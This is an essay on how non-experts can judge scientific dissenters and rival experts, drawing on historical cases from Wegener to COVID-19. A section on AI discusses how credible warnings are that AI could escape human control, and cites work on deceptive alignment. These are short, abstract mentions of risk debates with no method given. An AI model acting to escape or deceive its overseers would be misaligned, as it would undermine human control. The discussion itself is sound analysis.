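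Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, argue that geologists could rationally have accepted the theory on the evidence they had. They argue that land bridges made of light rock could not have sunk into the denser ocean floor. They also estimate that three kinds of evidence, from ancient climates, fossils and rocks, were each nine times as likely if continents had moved as if they hadn't. If the three were independent, their ratios would multiply to 729, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 88% before anyone counted the evidence against drift. But these ratios are judgments, and if each were 2 instead of 9, the probability would rise only to about 7.5%.

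A layperson in 1930 therefore had good reason to withhold belief. Geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, after magnetic measurements of rocks and the ocean floor showed that continents had moved. Trefil says the change took less than five years. They adopted plate tectonics, which differs from Wegener's theory in that the moving plates include the ocean floor. Wegener had also expected Greenland to be moving about 100 times faster than it is.

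### Semmelweis and the critics he didn't answer

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and one by midwives, and childbed fever killed far more women in the doctors' clinic. The doctors often came straight from dissecting corpses. In May 1847 Semmelweis, a junior doctor there, began making them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate in their clinic fell from above 7% in 1840–1846 to 1.27% in 1848.

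*Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) found, in documents from the time, that critics doubted his doctrine explained the drop in deaths at his clinic. In the popular story, a version of which appears in *Ignaz Semmelweis* (Schreiner, 2020), doctors were too proud to believe that their own hands were dirty. In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, published the clinic's yearly figures. A Paris medical journal replied that epidemics of childbed fever rise and fall unpredictably, so the drop might have had some other cause. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, made the same objection.

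The objection was reasonable at first. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that 3.04% of the women still died in the last seven months of 1847. One of Semmelweis's supporters, Ferdinand von Hebra, made the early results look better than they were. He reported that washing had cut the death rate from 18% to 2.45%, but the 18% came from only April and May 1847. In each of the three months before April, the rate had been below 4%.

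By 1849 the objection was much weaker. Lynøe and colleagues point out that the hospital assigned women to the two clinics by the day of the week, which made the groups comparable. In 1848 the death rates were 1.27% in the doctors' clinic and 1.33% in the midwives'. A fading epidemic would not easily explain why a gap that had lasted for years had closed. (Lynøe and colleagues say that the 1848 figures stayed unpublished until 1861, but Wieger's article had included them.)

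Semmelweis tried to answer the objection with experiments on rabbits, but he published no full account of his work until 1861. He wrote that he disliked polemics and had left many attacks unanswered. Then, in open letters, he called his opponents murderers and one of them a "medical Nero", as Schreiner reports. Anyone applying Anderson's tests in the 1850s would have marked him down for responsibility, and the letters would have lowered his mark further. But the letters came more than ten years after the Paris journal's reply, so they can't explain why doctors first rejected his work.

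Historians and philosophers still argue about how much Semmelweis was to blame for the rejection of his work. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls it a myth that flaws in his character led doctors to reject it. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for. His admirers have added legends, including a glowing tribute that, according to *Searching for Semmelweis*, the surgeon Joseph Lister never gave.

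By 1849, the evidence strongly supported handwashing but gave much less support to Semmelweis's theory that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever. Lynøe and colleagues report that many doctors adopted the washing without accepting the theory.

### Marshall and Warren, Prusiner and Margulis

Marshall and Warren would have passed most of the tests, so they are a poor example of the tests going wrong. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) explains that after Marshall swallowed the bacteria he believed caused ulcers, he developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and took an antibiotic before an ulcer could form. *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000) instead repeats the popular story that he proved the theory by giving himself ulcers.

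Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients in 1982 and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. They wrote in *The Lancet* that such a study could not prove cause and effect. Thagard calls the mid-1980s evidence that bacteria caused ulcers "meager". Even specialists who were interested in the theory disliked how aggressively some speakers promoted it. A skeptical gastroenterologist told Good Morning America that Marshall had seemed like a zealot and had called his critics the "Acid Mafia".

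Better evidence came from a trial that Marshall and others published in 1988. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients who were free of the bacteria after treatment and in 61% of those who still had them. Other teams got similar results, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. A layperson who waited for that panel would have accepted the idea about ten years after Marshall did, but would never have believed more than the evidence supported.

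Prusiner studied scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. In 1982 he reported that the infectious agent stayed active after treatments that destroy genetic material but weakened after treatments that damage proteins. He named such agents prions and suggested that they might contain no genes. Critics accused him of seeking fame by naming something nobody had identified, but self-promotion isn't on Anderson's list. The evidence at the time showed that the agent needed a protein, but not whether it also had genes. In 1993 other researchers found that mice unable to make the protein did not catch scrapie, and Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997.

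Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Her evidence was suggestive, and genetic studies later confirmed the idea. She went on to question whether HIV causes AIDS, as did Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and wrote the foreword to a book by Duesberg. Anderson's marker for crackpot theories would have counted against both of them on every other subject. Applying the marker would have done little harm, because by then other scientists had confirmed their main work, so people could accept it without trusting either of them.

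### The dissenters nobody remembers

All five cases are famous because the dissenters were right. Most people who dissent from a scientific consensus are wrong, and the public soon forgets them. For example, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how Fenton Turck and Edward Rosenow each blamed bacteria for ulcers early in the 20th century, long before Marshall did. They picked the wrong bacteria, and other researchers could not reproduce their results. Rosenow thought the infection started around the mouth and recommended surgery to remove its source.

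Suppose 1,000 scientists dissent from the consensus in their fields and 20 of them are right. The tests are fairly good, in that 90% of the wrong dissenters fail them, but 40% of the right ones fail too.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the tests | 8 | 882 | 890 | 0.9% |
| Pass the tests | 12 | 98 | 110 | 10.9% |
| All dissenters | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

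Someone who rejects every dissenter who fails the tests will reject eight who are right, and that is a loss. But a layperson who hears that a dissenter has failed should still put the chance that the dissenter is right below 1%. Dissenters who pass are about 12 times as likely to be right as those who fail, though even they are usually wrong.

Suppose that history books mention all 20 of the right dissenters but only one in 50 of the wrong ones. Of the dissenters in the books who failed the tests, eight would be right and about 18 wrong. A reader would conclude that 31% of dissenters who fail the tests are right, more than 30 times the true figure. For the same reason, no list of vindicated scientists can show how well the tests work. Measuring that would require listing all the dissenters in a field at some past date, including the forgotten ones, and applying the tests to each. In *The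 Devil is in the (historical) details*, Oreskes adds that philosophers who praise dissent can overlook its use as a political tool, for instance against the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

Right and wrong dissenters can also look almost identical. John Lykoudis, a Greek family doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, and there is a good chance that his treatment worked, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticizes unproven treatments. But he relied on patients' testimonials, never identified the bacteria, and sold a patented pill that the authorities hadn't approved. A medical association fined him. The website compares him to Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with diet, enzymes and coffee enemas. Gonzalez also relied on testimonials, had trouble with regulators and asked for a proper trial. When his treatment was tested on pancreatic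 cancer, the patients who chose it survived a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.

### Believing a theory and testing it

In 1967 Lykoudis proposed a trial in which a state hospital would give 50 patients his pill and 50 the usual treatment. He told the Greek health minister that he could understand why officials would not approve his treatment, but not why they refused to test it. The philosopher Larry Laudan later drew a similar distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means spending time or money to find out whether it is. Pursuing a theory can make sense even if it is probably false.

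Suppose each correct theory among the 1,000 dissenters would be worth $50 million to the public, and a study could show for certain whether a dissenter was right. Studying a dissenter who passes the tests would then be worth up to 12/110 × $50 million, or about $5.5 million, and studying one who fails would be worth up to 8/890 × $50 million, or about $450,000. So a funder who believed none of the dissenters could still sensibly pay for a cheap study of one who had failed every test, provided the study was safe for its participants.

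A layperson in 1930 could therefore have withheld belief in Wegener's theory while a funder paid for better measurements of Greenland's position. The theory was a good candidate for funding because it predicted a movement that surveyors could look for.

### When waiting costs lives

No one died because geologists waited 50 years for evidence of continental drift, but women in Vienna died while doctors waited for proof of Semmelweis's theory. Telling those doctors that the theory was worth pursuing would not have been enough, because they also had to decide whether to wash their hands in the meantime.

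They could have washed without believing him. The doctors' clinic handled 3,556 births in 1848. Suppose a doctor thought there was only a 10% chance that washing would cut the death rate from 7% to 1.3%. Washing could still be expected to save

0.1 × 3,556 × 5.7% ≈ 20 women a year

at the cost of some time and sore skin. Doctors who doubted the theory were being reasonable, but those who refused to wash until someone proved it were not.

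A dissenter's advice can also kill people. Duesberg claimed that the drugs against HIV did more harm than good, and if he had been right, each month of treatment would have killed patients. Mbeki's government delayed providing the drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths. Mbeki could have funded research into Duesberg's theory while providing the drugs, without doing comparable harm.

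The distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory therefore answers only part of the objection. It works when people can wait, or when the dissenter's advice is easy and safe enough to follow without believing the theory. When they can't wait and the advice is demanding or dangerous, they have to judge how likely the dissenter is to be right. Anyone who relies on the tests to do this will sometimes let people die by ignoring a dissenter who failed the tests but was right.

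### Outsiders and unfashionable ideas in AI

Many of the early warnings about AI catastrophe came from people who would have done badly on Anderson's ladder. Transformer traces modern research on aligning AI with human values to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a degree who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and published much of his work online. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

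A few people with strong credentials had written about the danger earlier. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design even better machines, and that people would need it to be docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later Bostrom, at Oxford, and Russell, at Berkeley, brought the subject to a wider academic audience.

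Since Hinton and Bengio now give similar warnings, a layperson can no longer dismiss the danger because of who first wrote about it. But their support doesn't prove that the danger is real. Geologists accepted continental drift because of measurements, and no measurement has yet settled whether AI will escape human control. The evidence for Yudkowsky's theory is closer to what Wegener's had in 1930 than to what it had after the 1960s, and many theories that looked promising at that stage turned out to be false.

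The 2% in the example of the 1,000 dissenters assumes a consensus that is nearly always right, so it also doesn't apply to AI catastrophe. Where experts are divided, a novice might start by giving each side an even chance. If 500 of the 1,000 were right and the tests worked as before, 200 of the 650 who failed would be right, or 31%. Failing the tests would still count against someone on either side, but leave a substantial chance that they were right. Whether or not people believe the warnings, they can support research both into controlling AI and into whether the danger is exaggerated.

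Skeptics and worried researchers can both point out that the majority was once wrong about neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Many computer scientists lost interest in them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of simple versions, and again in the 1990s. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on them. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a public image-recognition competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

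The three were unfashionable but would have passed most of Anderson's tests, since they had doctorates in relevant fields, held research posts and published in peer-reviewed journals. Their success shows that a majority of AI researchers can misjudge what a technology will be able to do. It doesn't help a layperson judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the three now disagree about that risk.

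## Whether the tests protect scientific establishments

Wegener stood low on Anderson's ladder because he was a meteorologist, and the people who decided who counted as a geologist were the geologists he said were wrong. Cases like his suggest that the tests are circular, because nobody who distrusts a scientific establishment has reason to accept a test that depends on its approval. The charge has three premises and a conclusion:

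1. The tests rely on degrees, journal articles, grants and prizes.
2. Established scientists decide who gets these.
3. They tend to withhold them from people who threaten their theories or their standing, however good the work is.
4. So a source that threatens established scientists will tend to fail the tests, whatever its merits.

The first premise is true of the ladder and of the peer-review requirement in the responsibility test. It is mostly false of the honesty test, because sources can disclose who paid them and quote opponents accurately without a journal's permission.

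The second premise is true, but no single group controls every journal. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* that challenged a core belief of conservation biology. According to *The Science Police* in Issues in Science and Technology, the first reviewer argued that the paper's "large policy implications" raised the bar for accepting it. The third premise describes this kind of treatment. But the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, another leading journal, published the work later that year.

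Scientists can also become famous by overturning an accepted theory, which counts against the third premise. But *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) describes a dilemma for experts in a minority. They can agree in public while doubting in private, or speak up and accept the consequences. If many hide their doubts, a consensus will look stronger than it is, and a layperson will have no way to see the missing dissent.

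Even if all three premises are partly true, the conclusion is too strong. Suppose that 20% of reliable scientists and 80% of unreliable ones fail to get their work into good journals. A novice who gave a scientist a 50% chance of being reliable should lower it to 20% if the scientist fails. Now suppose that hostile reviewers raise these failure rates to 50% and 90% for anyone who threatens the establishment. The novice should still lower the estimate for a challenger who fails, but only to about 36%. Failure would be uninformative only if reliable and unreliable challengers failed equally often.

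### When dissent does harm

Established scientists may also have good reason to resist some dissenters. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that dissent from a hypothesis holds back knowledge if it meets four conditions:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards;
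- the research avoids errors that would hurt producers by risking errors that would hurt the public;
- the two kinds of error mostly hurt different people.

They illustrate the second and third conditions with research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone estrogen. Among low-dose studies, 90% of the government-funded ones found a link to harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen. This choice made false alarms less likely but real dangers easier to miss, and it broke a published guideline on choosing test animals.

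Bad research on a subject with no money at stake does little damage. Physicists can ignore a poor argument against relativity, but climate scientists have had to answer the same poor arguments about the climate repeatedly, and Michael Mann needed legal advice to deal with Joe Barton's demands for his records.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* that targeting dissent is misguided and dangerous. They think any criterion strict enough to catch bad dissent will also catch good science. Furman's review of their book *The Fight against Doubt* gives their examples of people whom a test based on money would catch. Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the climate panel, had investments in alternative energy.

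Miller explains in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that they also criticize Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say vaccines are unsafe, hurt drug companies rather than help them, so the third condition misses two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. Biddle and Leuschner never claimed to cover every case, but leaving out these two makes their account less useful. The problem with the second condition is that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one side discards as noise what the other regards as a signal.

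Miller tries to repair the account by asking whether dissenters' standards could have produced an unwelcome result, rather than whether dissenters follow the usual standards. In 2001 an industry researcher found that almost all the ladybugs that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs. A layperson who knew about both experiments could see what was wrong without trusting any entomologist.

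Miller also asks whether a dissenting view would impose unfair risks on anyone, but this test doesn't help when the dispute is about the risks themselves. Mainstream doctors thought it unfair to deny patients drugs against HIV, while Duesberg's supporters believed those drugs were poisoning patients. Miller advises accepting the predictions of whichever side's view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but someone in Mbeki's position would still have to decide whom to believe.

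De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection is much stronger against using the tests to exclude people than against using them as markers. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial stake would have silenced Offit. A layperson who discounts his word can still accept that vaccines are safe, relying on the many scientists who have no such investments. Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, adds that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous.

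Intemann and de Melo-Martín's *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* recommends concentrating on trust between scientists and the public instead. Mbeki's case supports this recommendation. By Furman's account, Mbeki turned to other sources because he suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of at least implicit racism. Proving that Duesberg failed a test would not have removed that suspicion.

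### Whose knowledge earns credentials

Standpoint theorists such as the feminist philosopher Sandra Harding argue that people with little power can often see things that those in charge miss, and that research should start from their experience more often. Another feminist philosopher, Miranda Fricker, uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving speakers less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. If prejudice affects who gets a doctorate or a grant, it also affects whom a layperson trusts when using Anderson's ladder.

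An entire field can share such a prejudice without anyone being dishonest. Furman describes how biologists influenced by sexist stereotypes portrayed the human egg as passively waiting for sperm and neglected its chemical activity. These biologists could have passed every test of honesty and responsibility.

People can have relevant knowledge without having credentials. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists first expected to restrict sheep sales for three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The scientists had assumed that the soil would trap radioactive cesium, as clay does, but the hill soil was peaty. The farmers warned that an experiment on fenced plots would fail because hill sheep do badly when penned. The scientists went ahead with it and later abandoned it.

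These farmers would have been on the bottom rung of the ladder, but they knew more than the scientists about how hill sheep live, though not about cesium. A layperson can allow for this by asking who has direct experience of each part of a question. Mormina (2022), in *Knowledge, Expertise and Science Advice During COVID-19*, similarly argues that governments that claimed to follow the science in the pandemic drew on too narrow a range of expertise.

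### Giubilini and Watson on public trust

Giubilini and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can be an authority on matters of public interest without the public's trust. Their main case is from September 2021, when Britain's vaccine committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, citing uncertainty about the risk of heart inflammation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. The British government then authorized the vaccines anyway, partly to avoid disruption to schools.

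Goldman's five sources of evidence would not have helped a parent much. Both groups of experts had good credentials and comparable records, and which side had the majority depended on whom the parent counted. Giubilini and colleagues also doubt that anyone can define experts as people who are usually right, because checking this would require already knowing the answers. They don't think recognition by other experts is enough either, because a field must matter to the public before its members have public authority. They conclude that experts need trust and should earn it by admitting uncertainty, disagreement and the value judgments behind their advice.

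Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that trust can't put anyone in a better position to know. Nobody believed Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, but she was right. If the American agency had been humble and candid and the British committee neither, that would not have shown the vaccine was safe for children. The public and other doctors should have suspended judgment. Watson also doubts that openness reliably produces trust, and warns that frauds can imitate humility.

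Letting public opinion overrule experts can also backfire. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil installation, in deep water. Environmental groups objected, and Shell dismantled it on land. According to Watson, all parties later accepted an analysis showing that sinking it would have done less environmental harm. Some academics had supported the protesters, however, so the dispute wasn't purely between laypeople and experts.

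Watson is right about what people should believe. Giubilini and colleagues define authority as the extent to which people trust an expert, so an expert whom nobody trusts has no authority, even though that expert may be right. However, Watson bases objective authority on the training, review and scrutiny that experts give one another, and someone who makes the circularity charge distrusts exactly those processes.

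Watson's more helpful, practical suggestion is that a layperson ask an expert in a neighboring field whom they already have reason to trust. A pediatrician, for example, knows enough about vaccine research to notice serious problems but doesn't need a vaccine researcher's approval to keep working. In *Handling disagreement in vaccine research*, Popa (2025) focuses on trustworthy institutions rather than trustworthy experts.

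### The *Lancet* letter

Established scientists can fail the tests too. On February 19, 2020, *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and declared no competing interests. One of them, Peter Daszak, led EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had used US government grants to fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. His organization would have been in serious trouble if the virus had escaped from there.

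That November the campaign group US Right to Know published emails obtained through public records requests. They showed that Daszak had drafted the letter and had not wanted readers to trace it to any one organization or person. In June 2021, 16 months after the letter appeared, *The Lancet* published a much fuller statement of his interests.

The letter did badly on honesty because it hid an important interest and treated anyone who suspected a laboratory accident as a conspiracy theorist, although some were qualified scientists asking a reasonable question. The 27 signatures were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because readers didn't know that an interested party had organized them. The ladder would not have revealed any of this, since many of the signers were eminent.

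A careful layperson could have found part of the problem in February 2020, because published papers already named EcoHealth Alliance as a partner of the Wuhan institute. Daszak's role in writing the letter became public only when the emails were released.

The letter's failure means that its signers' endorsement doesn't count as support for a natural origin, but the failure isn't evidence that the virus came from a laboratory. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group judged that the available evidence favored a spillover from animals, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not provided information the group had requested.

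Applying the tests evenly means looking for the same faults on both sides before drawing a conclusion. Anderson did not do this for funding in the demonstration on global warming. US Right to Know, which obtained the emails, has interests too, since one of its largest donors is an association that campaigns against genetically modified food. But anyone can read the emails, so their value doesn't depend much on trusting the group. A layperson can also imagine the sides reversed. Someone who would have dismissed a letter blaming the laboratory because its organizer had hidden a stake in the answer should have dismissed this one too.

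### Testing the community

Anderson answers the circularity charge by counting a consensus only if the people who agree are diverse, so an establishment can't create one by promoting its friends. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (Levy and Savulescu, 2020) similarly argues that laypeople should defer on climate science and vaccines because many different kinds of people have examined these questions many times.

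The philosopher Helen Longino provides a way to test a whole community. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she sets four conditions for criticism to do its job:

| Condition | What the community must do | What a layperson can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Give critics recognized places to publish | Critical letters and failed replications in leading journals |
| Uptake | Change its views in response to good criticism | Corrections, revised estimates and replies that address the objection |
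| Shared standards | Have public standards that critics can appeal to | Written guidelines, such as the one on choosing test animals |
| Tempered equality | Judge arguments by their merit and not by the power of the person making them, while recognizing that some people know more | Serious replies to junior scientists and outsiders |

Climate science does well on the first two tests, as the climate panel's published replies to reviewers and the corrections to the hockey stick graph show. The debate on the origin of COVID-19 did worse. *The Lancet* printed a letter from 16 scientists who wanted an open discussion of both explanations, but only in September 2021, 19 months after the first letter.

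A layperson can often see whether critics have somewhere to publish and whether anyone replies, but it is harder to judge whether either side has taken criticism seriously. Miller asks who is to decide whether dissenters have ignored criticism and when a community may stop answering them. Established scientists and their critics will disagree about whether an objection has been dealt with.

Tempered equality is the condition most relevant to the circularity charge and the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see the papers a journal rejects or the ones scientists are too frightened to write. Scientists can also use shared standards as an excuse to exclude people, for example by ignoring a farmer who has never published anything.

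*Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends that expert committees publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court judges publish dissenting opinions. Laypeople would then know that some members disagreed and why, although a member who feared the consequences of dissenting might still keep quiet.

### Three establishments in AI

The circularity charge assumes a single establishment, but AI has at least three. Academic machine learning awards doctorates, conference papers and prizes. The leading companies control the best-paid jobs, most of the computing power and access to unreleased models. The donor-funded safety community offers grants, fellowships and a reputation on its own forums. The same person can be an insider in one and an outsider in another:

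| Source | Academic machine learning | Leading companies | Safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Outsider without a degree | Outsider | Insider who helped to found it |
| Yann LeCun | Insider with a Turing Award | Insider at Meta for about 12 years | Outsider and critic |
| Arvind Narayanan | Insider, as a Princeton professor | Outsider and critic | Outsider and critic |
| Anthropic's safety researchers | Mixed, as many publish outside academic venues | Insiders | Mostly insiders |

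As with the choice of field, the choice of establishment largely determines who ranks highly. By the standards of academic machine learning, LeCun ranks near the top and Yudkowsky at the bottom, while the safety community's standards roughly reverse that order. Anderson's tests include no criterion for choosing an establishment.

Each establishment can also make its critics look unqualified. Academics who thought research on AI catastrophe was fringe had little reason to hire people who did it. A company can refuse access to its models and then dismiss outsiders for not understanding them. Researchers who think the danger is slight may struggle to get grants from donors who think it is grave. But in 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest of these donors, awarded prizes to several skeptical entries in its essay contest on AI risk, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, though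 the contest was a small part of its spending.

Rival establishments make it harder for any one of them to silence a critic. In 2020 managers at Google told the researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She left in the dispute that followed, though she and Google disagreed about whether she had resigned or been fired. An academic conference accepted the paper after peer review and published it in March 2021.

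Approval from a rival establishment is also better evidence of a source's reliability than approval from its own. Suppose that a source's own establishment approves of 90% of its reliable members and 70% of its unreliable ones, while a rival approves of 50% of the reliable members and 20% of the unreliable ones. Praise from the source's own side would raise a 50% probability of reliability to 56%, and praise from the rival would raise it to 71%. By the same reasoning, criticism from a source's own side should count for more than criticism from a rival. However, people move between the three establishments, and some have belonged to all three, so a layperson should check where a source's supporters have worked and who has funded them.

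Which establishment a reader trusts matters much less for judging conduct than for judging expertise. An admirer of Yudkowsky and an admirer of LeCun will disagree about which man is the expert. But both can look up whether either man has misquoted a survey or hidden a source of income, and they should get the same answer.

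## Whether non-specialists can use the tests

Admirers of rival AI experts may agree on who misquoted a survey, but Levy argues that tests like Goldman's and Anderson's almost never help the people who most need them. These are people who have no idea whom to trust, and people who already trust the wrong side. The argument has five steps:

1. The criteria are sound. Reliable experts do tend to have better records, less compromising interests and more support from independent colleagues.
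2. In a dispute that lasts, both sides appear to meet the criteria.
3. It takes expertise to tell a side that really meets them from a side that only seems to.
4. A novice who tries anyway is judging a question beyond their competence, much as an epistemic trespasser does.
5. Such judgments are unreliable, so a novice who discovers that a belief rests on one has a reason to doubt the belief.

Credentials are an example of the second step. Robert Malone, who did early work on the technology behind mRNA vaccines, became a favorite authority of people who oppose COVID-19 vaccines. Groups that manufacture doubt about science have also set up their own institutions and prizes.

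Track records illustrate the third. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Even experts can disagree about what happened. One estimate links the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, yet other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession. To score economists and epidemiologists on their lockdown advice, a novice would first have to settle disagreements like this one.

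### Extending trust

According to Levy, everyone uses the criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. People who trust universities believe a professor, and people who trust a rival institution believe its prizewinners. Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers both respond sensibly to an expert's stated job title, but few in either group check the expert's record.

Some evidence from Europe fits this account. *Outsciencing the scientists* found that people in seven countries appealed to evidence whether or not they trusted scientists. *Misplaced trust in expertise* likewise argues that many false beliefs come from trusting the wrong experts rather than from distrusting experts in general. In early 2016, 76% of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, compared with 77% in 2021.

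Luc Montagnier, one of the mainstream scientists on Mbeki's AIDS panel, shows how extending trust can go wrong. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2008, but during the pandemic he helped spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Someone who had rightly preferred him to Duesberg, and kept trusting him, would have believed those claims.

### Checks that need no expertise

The third step of Levy's argument is the weakest, because Levy applies it to every marker. Levy counts people as trespassers only if they assess a field's evidence for themselves, and a reader who compares a quotation with the original isn't doing that. Most markers involve one question that anyone can answer and another that takes expertise:

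| Marker | What anyone can find out | What takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported survey | What the survey asked and found | Whether the survey was well designed |
| Conflict of interest | Who paid, if the source or sponsor says so | Whether the money affected the result |
| Unanswered criticism | Whether a reply exists | Whether the reply is any good |
| Agreement among experts | Whether they share data, funders or employers | Whether they rely on one another too much |
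| Track record | Whether clear forecasts came true | Whether the forecasts required the same skill |

Mbeki could have made one such check. The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, recounts an example from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1999 Mbeki decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, and cited a large scientific literature on its dangers. Papers critical of AZT did exist, but Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were out of date and that such papers were very rare by then.

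Duesberg's supporters could have answered that journals rejected papers like theirs, and a novice would have struggled to judge that reply. Someone who misquotes a survey can't blame journals for the misquotation.

Levy also argues that if a novice could settle a dispute with an easy check, people would already have made the check and the dispute would be over. But people often don't make easy checks. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, asked 10,527 people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The researchers took 97% as the correct answer. The average guess was 12 percentage points too low, and 72% of people underestimated the share. The participants were online volunteers, two-thirds of them with degrees, and the figure had been easy to find for more than a decade.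 A dispute can therefore last even when a useful check exists, if few people have made it.

Passing the easy checks still proves little, since a skilled advocate can quote accurately.

### Ghana's Ebola vaccine trials

In 2014 Ebola was killing people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ghana had no cases, but researchers planned to test two vaccines there, one from Janssen and one from GlaxoSmithKline. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, said the GlaxoSmithKline trial was unsafe and the country wasn't ready for it. The Academy was also worried that the trial would include children.

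Anderson's ladder would have helped very little. Regulating trials is the authority's job, but some of the academy's members were also experts on trials. The ladder also ranks individual scientists, but the sources here were two institutions. Most Ghanaians got their news from radio and television, where they heard little about anyone's qualifications or interests. Anderson assumes that people using the tests have finished high school, but in many rural areas where such trials take place, most people have not.

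A rumor spread that the trials were meant to bring Ebola into the country. People also remembered earlier research misconduct in Africa, so their suspicion had some basis. Parliament suspended the trials and allowed them again five months later, but by then they had lost momentum and never took place.

People the researchers invited to volunteer could have followed Anderson's advice, suspended judgment and stayed at home. Parliament couldn't suspend judgment, because stopping the trials was itself a decision with drawbacks. But it could have asked the authority to answer each of the academy's objections in public, including the one about children, so that people could at least see whether there were any answers. Part of the difficulty in Ghana was therefore that people lacked information, which is easier to supply than expertise.

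Scientists could supply much of this information themselves. Whenever they address the public, they could say where to confirm their degrees, which journal published the work, what their record is and whether other experts agree. Listeners could then verify a few facts instead of searching the whole web. Frauds can provide such a list too, so journalists would have to check it first. In Ghana, however, journalists made the alarm about the trials worse. They fairly complained that officials had not consulted people thoroughly enough, which the health minister admitted, but their sensational coverage left the public no better able to judge the trials.

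### What readers respond to

Experiments can show which markers affect readers. Researchers often report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.47 means that the average person in one group scores higher than 68% of the other group. With *d* = 0.10, the figure is 54%.

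Većkalov and colleagues asked people to guess the level of consensus, then told a random subset that 97% of climate scientists agree. This made their estimates of the consensus much more accurate, but had little effect on their own beliefs about the climate and no clear effect on their support for public action. People who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates at least as much as those who trusted them, mainly because their first guesses were further from the truth. This counts against the view that people accept only what their own side tells them. Levy can more easily explain the small change in belief, because someone can accept that scientists agree and still attribute the agreement to groupthink.

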